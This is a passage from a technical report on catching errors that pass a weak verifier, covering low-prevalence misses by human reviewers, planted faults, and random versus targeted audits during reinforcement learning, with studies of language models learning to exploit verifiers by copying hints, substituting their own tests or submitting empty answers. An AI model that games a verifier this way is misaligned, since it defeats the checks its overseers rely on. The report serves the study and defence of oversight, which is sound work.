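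Very rare faults are even easier to miss. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that players of a baggage-screening game were much less likely to detect illegal items that appeared less often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If bracket reviewers did equally badly with a fault present in 0.1 percent of designs, they would need about 11,100 reviews instead of 2,995. Engineers examine a design more slowly than players scan a bag, so the effect on them may be smaller.

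Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyzed 62 comparisons from 29 publications in their meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably decline. Larger studies found smaller shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses to people no longer paying attention.

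Adding reviewers may not catch more faults if a majority must agree to flag a design. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed student experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells. When only 10 percent of images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51 percent of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each of three independent reviewers has a 40 percent chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least two spot it is only 35 percent. Escalating a design whenever at least one reviewer objects would raise the chance of catching the fault to 78 percent, but would also produce more false alarms. The gain is smaller if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

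*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers and found that all the AI systems tested struggled to detect omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports the same weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried restored usable detection. This matters for design audits because many errors in accepted designs are omissions, such as a missing rib.

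### Planting known faults

The usual response to the low-prevalence effect is to mix known faults into the reviewers' work. In *threat image projection*, airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners afterwards that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it.

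*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted items with students who searched for letters. In one experiment they looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10 percent of ordinary trials. Of the planted targets, 80 percent were of one type. Detection of that type in ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other type rose from 66.9 to only 69.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. False alarms did not increase.

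In another experiment, all the planted targets were of one type, and people got no better at finding the other type. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the planted target. Planting brackets with thin ribs may therefore help reviewers find thin ribs but not poor welds. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting varied items might direct attention to a whole category, such as weapons, but they did not test this.

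Other experiments found that planted items mainly make people readier to report a fault. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) simulated screening and compared having two people read each image with having one person read it and use the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. With the more realistic images, the extra targets raised both detections and false alarms, and people became no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. In design audits, accepting more false alarms to get more detections may still be worthwhile if a false alarm requires only one more simulation.

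Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on those. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20 to 50 percent reduced misses and increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues improved the results further by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. When 20 percent of the known images showed cancerous cells, combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. They then averaged nine probability estimates, using the known images to correct first each person's estimates and then the average. This missed about 9 percent, with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. Correcting only the individual estimates made misses more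 common, because the average was still too low.

Operators can also use planted faults to measure *r*, as Evans and colleagues proposed for hospitals. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults, *r* is about 0.7. If they also find 14 real faults in 1,000 randomly chosen brackets, the corrected estimate of *s* is 1.4 percent divided by 0.7, or 2 percent. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* warns that nobody knows how closely its planted errors resemble natural ones, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected threats look unrealistic. For brackets, the most realistic faults to plant are accepted errors from earlier audits, but an *r* measured on those may overstate how often reviewers would catch a new exploit.

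## Random audits as a signal to an optimizer that expects nothing

Random audits can reduce accepted errors even if the generator forms no expectations about them. If the generator is *frozen*, meaning it produces designs without learning from the results, only its operators can respond to an audit. If it is still in training, audits also change its behavior by changing the rewards it is trained on.

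### A frozen generator

In the earlier batch of 1,000 passing brackets, operators who audit 10 percent and withdraw only the brackets that fail remove about 5 of the 50 accepted errors. If they instead reject the whole batch when any audited bracket fails, the batch goes into service only when the audit misses all 50 errors. The probability of that is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent.

| Audit rate (*q*) | Errors removed if operators withdraw only failed brackets | Chance of rejecting the batch if one failure is enough |
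|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 20% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

How operators respond to a failure therefore matters more here than how often they audit. But rejecting the batch discards 950 sound brackets, and the next batch from the same generator will probably fail too, so production stops until operators repair the generator or the verifier. The rule is also weaker against rarer errors, because with 5 errors in the batch instead of 50, a 10 percent audit rate leads to rejection only 41 percent of the time.

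It takes less work to look for the same fault in the other designs. Suppose 40 of the 50 faulty designs have a rib that yields under one particular combination of loads. A 10 percent audit has a 98.5 percent chance of catching at least one of them. Operators can then add that combination to the verifier, rerun it on the whole batch and remove all 40.

With best-of-*n* selection, operators can also audit the winner and move to the next candidate if it fails. In the earlier example, 1 percent of candidates were accepted errors, all lighter than the sound brackets. Among 100 candidates, operators would find one error on average before reaching the lightest sound bracket, so they would need about two strong checks for each bracket they keep.

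### A generator in training

During training, an accepted error earns *a* with probability 1 − *q* and *c* with probability *q*. Its average reward is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qc* = *a* − *q*(*a* − *c*)

This is less than *b*, the reward for a design that the verifier rejects, when

*q* > (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*)

The formula is Becker's condition in different symbols. The gain from an unnoticed violation is *g* = *a* − *b*, the loss from an exposed one is *L* = *b* − *c*, and their sum is *a* − *c*. But here training averages over rewards that the generator has already received, without anyone weighing the gain against the loss.

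Evolutionary versions of the inspection game work the same way. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), no individual is a rational maximizer, but strategies that pay better spread through the population. If *x* is the fraction of violators, the simplest equation of this kind makes *x* change at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)[(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*]

The bracket changes sign at Becker's threshold, so violations decline above that audit rate and spread below it.

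The caught reward has a large effect on the threshold. With the rewards that Li and colleagues used for programming problems, *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Caught reward (*c*) | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the same as any failure) | 100% |
| −2.5 | 50% |
| −11.5 | 20% |

If a caught error earns at least as much as an ordinary failure, accepted errors earn more on average than ordinary failures unless every design is audited. At *c* = −2.5 and an audit rate of 33 percent, an accepted error still earns about 1.5 on average. Random audits at that rate did not suppress accepted errors in Li and colleagues' experiments.

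Training compares each design with the others for the same prompt, so the threshold also depends on how many of the others are sound. If a fraction *m* of them are sound and the rest fail, their average reward is *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*. An accepted error earns less than this on average when *q* exceeds (1 − *m*)(*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*). At *c* = −2.5, this threshold is 25 percent if half of the others are sound and 50 percent if none are, so hard briefs, which yield fewer sound designs, need more audits than easy ones.

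In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the verifier. Some verifiers accepted empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The experiment included 12 pairs of runs, each with one run on hard problems and one on easy ones. In 7 pairs an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and in no pair did one take hold only on the easy problems. Few other answers to hard problems earned a reward, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy ones.

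Becker's cheapest policy, rare audits with a very heavy penalty, can fail in training because many methods divide each design's weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Li and colleagues prove that, with this division, no weight in a group of *K* designs can fall below −(*K* − 1)/√*K*, however heavy the penalty. For eight designs the limit is about −2.47.

Their example has four accepted errors and four honest failures, with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = −5.94. The threshold is 14 percent, and operators audit 28 percent. If they catch one error, it gets a weight of −2.42, but the three they miss get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 for an honest failure. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the errors receive a slightly positive weight, so training would not discourage them even at twice the threshold. If the method only subtracts the group's average, without dividing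 by its standard deviation, the threshold holds.

### An exploit has to appear before audits can discourage it

If *N* designs pass the verifier, audits produce *N* × *s* × *q* corrections on average, where *s* for a single exploit is the share of passing designs that use it. At an audit rate of 10 percent, an exploit that appears in 0.02 percent of passing brackets is corrected about once per 50,000 passing brackets, and an exploit the generator has not yet produced is never corrected. The factor *x* in the evolutionary equation plays the same role, since a penalty cannot change the rate of a violation that nobody commits. A human supplier might avoid a new trick after seeing a competitor fined for an old one, but a generator does so only if training against the old one happens to make the new one less likely.

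A reward also can't reinforce a pattern until the generator produces it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as how often the generator produces it multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it. In one run, the verifier was known to accept such patterns, but the model produced only 5 of them in 76,800 answers, and no exploit took hold. For their main runs, they therefore planted 14 patterns in earlier training data. In the 12 runs where an exploit then took hold, the first to do so always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

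This delay gives operators time to detect an exploit through audits. Before an exploit had spread to roughly 5 percent of test answers, the verifier had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. Lyu and colleagues ran no audits, but randomly auditing 10 percent of rewarded answers would have exposed about 23 to 80 examples, and auditing 1 percent would have exposed about 2 to 8. Operators who act on what they find can therefore catch an exploit early, even at an audit rate far too low to make it unprofitable.

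Blocking one exploit may only lead to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule rejecting the pattern that had taken hold first. A different pattern took hold in each 300-step run, only 10 and 20 steps later. The planted patterns made a replacement easy to find, so the delay might be longer for a generator with fewer exploits available.

A low *s* at the start of training is also weak evidence of safety. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when language models begin to exploit their verifiers, found that a model that rarely exploits its verifier at first may discover an exploit and quickly come to rely on it. Some developers therefore audit throughout training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes regular audits for shortcuts that earlier screening missed and a grader that gives confirmed exploits zero reward. The audits also guide repairs to the training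 tasks. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent throughout, but this figure excludes any that the grader missed.

### Randomness provides breadth, not surprise

Inspectors choose people at random so that nobody can predict the next inspection. A non-anticipating optimizer doesn't make predictions, so operators could publish the selections in advance without losing anything, as long as the selections never reach the generator's inputs. Random selection is still useful because it gives every kind of design the same chance of being audited.

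Suppose *a* = 3.5, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −2.5, so the threshold is 50 percent, and operators can audit 60 percent of passing brackets. If they choose at random, an accepted error of any kind earns −0.1 on average, less than an honest failure. If they instead audit every bracket above 2 kilograms, which at first is also 60 percent, a heavy accepted error earns −2.5 and a light one earns the full 3.5. Training then favours light, faulty brackets, even if nobody outside the audit team knows the rule. As the output shifts below 2 kilograms, there are fewer audits and fewer failed audits, so the programme may appear to succeed while *s* rises. The audit rate has to exceed the threshold for each kind of design the generator can produce, so the lowest rate matters more than the average.

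Li and colleagues saw accepted errors shift away from the prompts that a fixed rule audited. At each training step they audited the eight prompts with the fewest passing answers, and a caught error earned only the fail reward. The share of accepted errors on prompts where at least 12 of 16 answers passed, which were seldom audited, rose from about half to over 80 percent. Part of this shift would happen under any rule, because accepted errors themselves count as passing answers. When a caught error instead earned a reward of −2.5, the same rule nearly eliminated accepted errors before they could spread to other prompts. A fixed rule can therefore work if it suppresses errors faster than they shift to prompts it seldom audits.

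Research on faulty verifiers helps explain why random gaps do less harm than consistent ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals with deliberately faulty verifiers. When the verifier accepted wrong answers at random, the models learned more slowly but eventually reached similar accuracy. When it accepted every answer that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write code and invent its output.

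A generator can learn to repeat a kind of wrong answer that the verifier consistently rewards, but wrong answers accepted at random give it no pattern to repeat. Random audits leave to chance which accepted errors escape detection, so they do not favour one kind over another. However, they do not make the verifier's own faults random, and below the threshold, accepted errors as a group still earn more reward than honest failures.

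Structural engineers use random sampling to cover many load cases, even with optimizers that don't learn. A real structure may have hundreds of load cases, and the standard method solves a large finite element problem for each one at every step. *Stochastic Sampling for Structural Topology Optimization with Many Load Cases* (Zhang, de Sturler and Paulino, 2016) describes a method that solves only five or six randomly sampled problems at each step and reaches similar final designs. Sampling the same few load cases every time would let the optimizer remove material that only the others need. Drawing a new sample at each step means every listed load case can influence the design, though unlisted loads still have no effect.

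### When the share of accepted errors grows

Random audits are also the basis of a training method by Moya and colleagues. They begin by working out when *s* grows without audits. They assume that the verifier accepts every sound design and rewards all passing designs equally, and that training changes the generator smoothly in whatever direction raises acceptance fastest.

Each group of designs has a direction in which a small change to the generator's parameters raises the group's probability fastest in proportional terms. Let *v*S, *v*E and *v*R be these directions, with their rates as lengths, for sound designs, accepted errors and rejected designs. Then *s* grows when

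(*v*E − *v*S)·(*v*S − *v*R) + *s*‖*v*E − *v*S‖² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if changes that favour sound designs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over sound designs. For example, thinner ribs may help a bracket meet a mass limit, and the accepted errors may have the thinnest ribs. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *s* because accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of passing designs, so they can reinforce their own growth.

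In the simplest case, with one design of each kind and no shared features, *s* grows only if accepted errors already outnumber sound designs. With shared features, *s* can start growing much earlier. In simulations where two-thirds of designs initially passed, *s* rose from a starting value of 30 percent.

The number of sound designs may increase for a while even as *s* grows, because more designs pass overall. But if acceptance rises from 60 to 80 percent of all designs while *s* rises from 10 to 40 percent, the proportion of designs that are sound falls from 54 to 48 percent. In the simulations, correctness fell immediately when *s* started at 50 percent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 percent, and kept rising when it started at 10 percent. The starting value of *s* does not determine the outcome by itself, because changing only the features of the rejected designs could also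 determine whether correctness fell.

The verifier's record can't be used to detect this, because it follows the same distribution whether or not the passing designs contain errors. Moya and colleagues extend that proof by comparing two worlds. In the first, some passing designs are sound and others are faulty, and in the second, those labels are swapped. The verifier accepts all of these designs in both worlds. If training starts from the same generator and makes the same random draws, it therefore produces the same first designs, rewards and update in both worlds, and the same results at every later step.

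A monitor that uses only the record must therefore classify a given design the same way in both worlds, and it is wrong in one of them. Likewise, any adjustment to training that makes errors rarer in one world makes sound designs rarer in the other. The common technique of penalizing a generator for moving too far from its starting point therefore cannot be guaranteed to work, though it may still work on a given task. Engineering knowledge that excludes one of the two worlds would remove this limitation.

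### The projected audit correction

An audit provides the missing information by showing whether a particular passing design is sound. Moya and colleagues use it to adjust each training update in three steps:

1. They estimate the direction that would make accepted errors more likely. Each error that an audit exposes counts as 1/*q*, as in the Horvitz-Thompson correction, to stand for those that escaped.
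2. They remove the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate, which is called a projection.
3. They subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

The second step is needed because sound and faulty designs share parameters, so training against the faulty ones can also suppress the sound ones. After the projection, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is currently growing, so an equal number of sound designs must replace any accepted errors it removes.

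The main theorem assumes that audits cover every accepted error that the generator has any chance of producing, throughout training. It also assumes that the correction always keeps some minimum effectiveness, κ. If λ is the correction's strength and *D* is the greatest pressure towards errors from the verifier's rewards, then at time *t*

*s*(*t*) ≤ *e*^(−λκ*t*) *s*(0) + (*D*/4λκ)(1 − *e*^(−λκ*t*))

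The first term is what remains of the initial share, and it shrinks over time. The second persists as long as the verifier keeps rewarding errors. If *D* is 0.4 and λκ is 2, the limit on *s* falls towards 5 percent.

Random audits can estimate the full correction without examining every design if each passing design has a known, positive chance of selection. A fixed audit set cannot estimate the correction for errors outside it. In simulations with a small neural network, accepted errors remained common when a fixed set covered only a small part of them and nearly disappeared when it covered more.

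The correction can work at a low audit rate because it effectively raises the penalty for each caught error as audits become rarer. Without the projection, a correction of strength λ has the same average effect as deducting λ from the reward of every accepted error, or λ/*q* from each one caught. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the reward for a caught error is 1 − λ/*q* and the threshold is *q*/λ, so *q* exceeds the threshold whenever λ is greater than 1. At a low audit rate, however, the correction is noisy because it depends on only a few caught errors.

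### The language-model test

The test used the digit-replacement task mentioned earlier, in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The verifier checks only the last pair, which is correct in each prompt's hint, so a copied hint passes. Moya and colleagues first trained the half-billion-parameter model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. At that point, 69.5 percent of its answers passed and 30.5 percent were correct. They then ran reinforcement learning for 20 rounds, with 320 answers in all, and repeated each version five times.

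Without audits, acceptance rose to 99.4 percent and correctness fell to 2.2 percent. With audits, the results on new problems were:

| Audit rate (*q*) | Correct, with projection | Accepted errors, with projection | Correct, without projection | Accepted errors, without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

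At the 25 percent rate, the projected version needed an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection did not improve the final results, but it sped up learning. Under full auditing, correctness on a separate set of problems after five rounds was 85.0 percent with the projection and 65.6 percent without it.

The conditions were favourable to audits. The model was small, the task was synthetic, and the audits were always right. Accepted errors made up 56 percent of passing answers at the start, and they all came from essentially one exploit, so even a quarter of the audits found plenty of examples. If the exploit had begun in one passing answer in 1,000, the 72 audits would probably have found none at first, and there would have been nothing to correct.

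The projected correction did badly when Li and colleagues later tested it on a larger model, which had three billion parameters and wrote short programs for arithmetic puzzles. The audit rate was 28 percent. The original version made the model collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their training algorithm, and the original guarantees no longer applied. In a single run of each version, accepted errors rose from about 25 percent of all answers to 64.8 percent with the projection and fell to 15.2 percent without it. Li and colleagues point out that the method leaves the verifier's reward in place, so every update still reinforces accepted errors, and the projection prevents the correction from opposing that reward directly.

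Both tests also relied on audits that never missed an error. If the strong check detects only a fraction *r* of accepted errors, an accepted error earns less than an honest failure only when *rq* exceeds (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*). With *a* = 3.5, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −2.5, that threshold is 50 percent, so reviewers who catch 30 percent of errors would fall short even if they reviewed every design. Full review would be enough only if *c*, the reward for a caught error, were below −6.5.

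## Spending a limited audit budget during training

A team that can audit only a third of its passing designs must decide which to audit and what reward to give an accepted error that an audit exposes. Li and colleagues studied both choices on programming tasks, where the strong check is a fuller set of tests. They found that a budget too small for random audits to work can be enough if operators audit where accepted errors gain the most.

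### How group-relative training rewards an accepted error

The experiments used *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the form of reinforcement learning introduced earlier, in which an answer's weight is its reward minus the average for all answers to the same prompt, usually divided by their standard deviation. The weight therefore depends on the answer's siblings, the other answers in its group. Suppose a generator proposes 16 brackets for one brief, with *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.5. If only one bracket passes, the average reward is 0.69 and the passing bracket is 2.81 above it. If 15 pass, the average is 3.31 and each passing bracket is only 0.19 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into weights of 3.75 and 0.25. In general, if *k* of *K* answers pass, each passing answer has a weight of

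√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*)/(*Kk*))

A faulty bracket that the verifier accepts and the audit misses gets the same weight as a sound one. Training therefore reinforces it most on briefs where almost no other design passes.

### Removing the push or reversing it

An obvious choice is to treat an exposed error like any other failure. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a training method for coding agents in which a confirmed exploit gets zero reward, the same as a failed program.

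Suppose 4 of the 16 brackets pass, all four are accepted errors, and operators audit all four. The weights before dividing by the standard deviation are:

| Reward for each accepted error | Weight of each accepted error | Weight of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

With a caught reward of 0.5, all 16 brackets earn the same reward and the group has no effect on training. The audit stops this group from reinforcing the errors but doesn't discourage them, and training still reinforces errors in unaudited groups. If the group also contained sound brackets, a caught error would fall below the average and get a negative weight even at 0.5. Treating errors as failures is therefore least effective on hard briefs that yield no sound designs.

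Li and colleagues instead set *c* to 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below the fail reward as the pass reward is above it. They call this the *reflected penalty* because it exactly reverses every weight in a group like this one.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

The selection rule audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until it reaches the budget. If the next group is too large for what remains, the rule audits it with a probability that makes the expected amount of auditing equal the budget.

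For example, suppose five groups of 16 brackets contain 30 passing brackets in total, and operators can afford ten audits:

| Passing brackets in the group | Weight of an uncaught error | Chance that the rule audits the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.68 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 37.5% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0% |

The first three groups use seven audits, and the remaining three would cover three-eighths of the fourth group. If every passing bracket is an accepted error, the weights on errors add up to 27.1 without audits. With the reflected penalty, the rule lowers the expected total to −9.9, so training discourages the errors overall. Auditing each group with a probability of one third also uses ten audits on average, but leaves the total at +9.0.

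Li and colleagues proved that their rule minimizes this total among rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by pass count and give every caught error the same reward. The proof assumes that an audit in a group with more passes is never worth more than one in a group with fewer. This assumption could fail if accepted errors are concentrated in groups where most answers pass.

### Results on two programming tasks

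The two tasks were LeetCode, a set of programming problems, and Countdown-Code, in which a model writes short programs for arithmetic puzzles. The model exploited LeetCode mainly by substituting its own tests, and Countdown-Code mainly by changing the target number.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| What training changed | A small set of added parameters | All parameters |
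| Answers per step | 16 for each of 16 prompts | 8 for each of 32 prompts |
| Pass, fail and reflected rewards | 3.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 |
| Accepted errors at the start | 24.2% of all answers | 25.4% of all answers |
| Audit budget | 33% of passing answers | 28% of passing answers |

Each run lasted 40 steps. Li and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds, which vary the chance events in training, and ran most of the others once or twice. In LeetCode, with the reflected penalty, the results over the last ten steps were:

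| Audit method | Accepted errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| No audits (one run) | 53% |
| Random single answers | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

The targeted audits removed nearly all accepted errors within about ten steps in all three runs. They also required fewer audits, about 1,350 per run compared with 2,575 for random groups. The budget was a fraction of passing answers, so the number of audits fell as accepted errors disappeared.

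In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of targeted audits exposed an error, compared with 44 to 46 percent of audits in random groups. The errors that targeted audits found also had larger weights. On problems kept out of training, 49 to 62 percent of answers were wrong but accepted by the verifier after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3 percent after targeted audits. The share of correct answers did not differ detectably.

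In Countdown-Code, a single run with random group audits ended with accepted errors in 50 percent of answers, compared with 0.1 percent for targeted audits. The random audits also used the strong check 69 percent more, and the resulting model's solve rate on the test puzzles was 5.3 percentage points lower.

Targeting the audits did not by itself prevent accepted errors. The eight-prompt rule from the previous section gave caught errors only the fail reward, and it left accepted errors in 46 percent of late LeetCode answers, compared with 42 percent for eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the same rule left accepted errors in 0.04 percent of late answers.

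Even auditing every passing answer did not reliably remove the exploit when caught errors earned only the fail reward. Accepted errors ended at 1.4, 8.4 and 21.1 percent in three runs, while the reflected penalty eliminated them in all three. One reason is that a program that substitutes its own tests can still be correct, so it passes the audit and keeps its reward. After random group audits, 84 to 95 percent of late answers substituted their own tests, and 39 to 50 percent of those were correct. A bracket generator could similarly keep thinning ribs because many thinned ribs happen to be strong enough.

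### The deterrence condition beside these results

Under the deterrence condition from the previous section, an accepted error earns less on average than an honest failure when the audit rate *q* exceeds (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*). With the reflected penalty, *a* − *c* is twice *a* − *b*, so the threshold is always one half. The budgets of 0.33 and 0.28 were both below this threshold, so uniform random audits should fail, and they did in both tasks. This comparison is this report's own calculation, not one from Li and colleagues.

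In the LeetCode exploit, substituting the tests changes the reward only when the program is wrong. An accepted error should therefore be compared with an honest failure, even if many of the program's siblings are correct.

Targeted audits succeeded at an overall audit rate below the threshold because the rule audits every passing answer in some groups and none in others. With a 20 percent budget, it reduced accepted errors to 0.1 and 0.3 percent in two LeetCode runs, using less than two-thirds as many audits as with a 33 percent budget. With a 10 percent budget it failed, leaving accepted errors at 40 and 45 percent, because the few audited groups could not outweigh reinforcement in the others.

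### Where the condition misleads

A heavier penalty lowers the threshold on paper. At *c* = −11.5 in LeetCode it is 20 percent, so random audits at 40 percent should work easily. Whether they did depended on how Li and colleagues grouped the audits and computed the weights:

| Audits | Caught reward (*c*) | Audit rate (*q*) | Threshold | Accepted errors in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
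| Random whole groups, LeetCode | −11.5 | 40% | 20% | Over 30% in both runs |
| Random single answers, LeetCode | −11.5 | 40% | 20% | Under 2% in one run, 13.7% in the other |
| Random single answers, Countdown-Code | −5.94 | 28% | 14% | 19.1% in one run |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | −5.94 | 28% | 14% | Under 1% in three runs |

The two Countdown-Code rows point to the division by the standard deviation as the cause. In a fully audited group whose passing answers are all errors, a penalty of −11.5 spreads the rewards further apart than −2.5 does, but the division cancels the difference, so the errors get the same weights under either penalty. Each audited group discourages errors exactly as strongly as an identical unaudited group encourages them, so for such groups the threshold remains 50 percent however large the penalty.

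Auditing single answers works differently from auditing whole groups because one heavy penalty also shrinks the positive weights of uncaught errors in the same group. Li and colleagues calculated the effect for a group with eight accepted errors, two correct answers and six failures, audited at a rate of 40 percent with *c* = −11.5. The expected total weight on the errors, divided by the size of the group, was +0.03 with whole-group audits and −0.15 with single audits. With a caught reward of 0, whole-group audits were slightly better.

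The division can also make a light penalty work better than the condition implies, because in a group made up entirely of errors, any caught reward below *b* reverses the weights almost completely after the division. With *c* = −0.25, the threshold is 80 percent, yet targeted audits at 33 percent suppressed accepted errors in the only LeetCode run with this setup.

The heavy penalty also gave a misleading early result when Li and colleagues combined it with targeted audits at a budget of 10 percent. Accepted errors fell to 2.0 percent around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2 percent by the last five steps. When training continued with a fresh optimizer, the error rate reached 44.9 percent within ten more steps.

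With the 10 percent budget, Li and colleagues succeeded when they increased the correction after the division, multiplying the change in the audited groups' weights by 3.1. Accepted errors ended at 0.04 percent in a single run. This took 456 audits, about a third as many as the 33 percent budget used.

The total weight on accepted errors at the start of training predicted whether those errors would persist better than the deterrence condition did. Li and colleagues calculated this total for each audit policy on about 1,000 prompts. They predicted that accepted errors would nearly disappear if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded it beforehand, but wrong in three of the four LeetCode runs with heavy penalties and random audits at 40 percent. A more negative total also did not always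 lead to fewer accepted errors. In a test that began later in training, one rule lowered the total further than the standard targeted rule did but left accepted errors at 48 percent, compared with 31 percent under the standard rule.

### Unbiased corrections and their cost in accuracy

Random audits can also match a full audit on average if operators enlarge each correction to make up for the audits they skipped. The blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026) examined this approach for coding agents. According to Li and colleagues, the post used a fixed collection of coding runs, without training a model, to measure how much different random audit schemes varied around the result of running the full test suite on everything.

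One of its methods corrects the weights of a whole group. Suppose an accepted error has a weight of +1.68, and a full audit of its group would change this to −1.68. If operators audit the group with probability 0.33, they divide the change of −3.35 by 0.33 and add the result to the original weight, which gives about −8.5. If they don't audit the group, the weight stays at +1.68. The weight averages −1.68 over both outcomes, the same as under a full audit, but no single update uses that value.

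Sakib and colleagues favoured groups with more passes because they wanted a low-variance estimate. If operators audit each group with probability one quarter and count each error found as four, a group with one error adds either 0 or 4 to the estimated total, while a group with ten adds either 0 or 40. Auditing the larger group more often reduces the larger swing, which can lower the estimate's variance. Li and colleagues wanted to change the generator's behavior, so they favoured groups with fewer passes, where an uncaught error receives the most reinforcement.

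These aims don't always conflict. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the weights in Countdown-Code, the probabilities also fell as the number of passes rose. A group with few passes takes few audits to check, and its passing answers have large weights.

They then tested two unbiased corrections in training. One was the group-level method, and the other enlarged the penalty for each caught answer, as in the Horvitz-Thompson correction. Moya and colleagues also weight caught errors this way, and note that doing so does not correct for systematic mistakes in the audits.

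In Countdown-Code, the single-answer and group-level corrections both reduced accepted errors to about 2 percent or less, but models trained with them solved fewer test puzzles than models trained with targeted audits. The gap was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points for the single-answer correction and 8.0 to 11.5 for the group-level one. In the run with the 11.8-point gap, the model solved about 41 percent of the puzzles, compared with 52 percent under targeted audits.

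The length limit cut off some of the models' answers, but this does not explain the gap. When Li and colleagues let the models finish 1,779 cut-off answers from the comparison with single-answer corrections, only 9 were correct.

The likely cause is noise, since the full audit that these methods imitate did not lead to the same loss in performance. Models trained with a full audit stayed within about two points of those trained with targeted audits in all three runs, although the targeted audits used only 28 percent as many strong checks. When the group-level method was changed to give groups with fewer passes a higher probability of being audited, it recovered 6.8 points in one run and finished 1.2 points behind targeted audits. To choose those probabilities, however, Li and colleagues first ran the strong check on 5,250 passing answers, more than three times the number of strong checks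 in the run itself.

In LeetCode, the group-level correction suppressed accepted errors in two of three runs and left 3.4 percent in the third. Accuracy did not detectably fall, but this is weak evidence that the noise was harmless, because accuracy on this task barely changed even when accepted errors were widespread.

### Small models, short runs and a reliable strong check

Both models were small, and each run began after about a quarter of answers had become accepted errors. The experiments therefore show that targeted audits can suppress an established exploit, but not that they would prevent a new one from emerging. The runs were also too short, at 40 steps, to show whether the exploit would return later, and the relapse under the heavy penalty suggests that it might.

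Li and colleagues also assumed that the strong check was reliable, and in both tasks they could run it on every answer to measure the results. A physical test of a bracket would cost far more, and a strong check that misses some errors would push the generator towards them. The targeting rule also gives some groups no chance of an audit, so operators would still need some random audits to estimate *s*.

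## Held-out tests: what they catch and what they miss

Operators can often run a held-out test on every design that passes the visible tests, which avoids the sampling problems of audits. But the held-out test helps only if it fails designs that the visible tests wrongly passed. Let *h* be the probability that it fails such a design.
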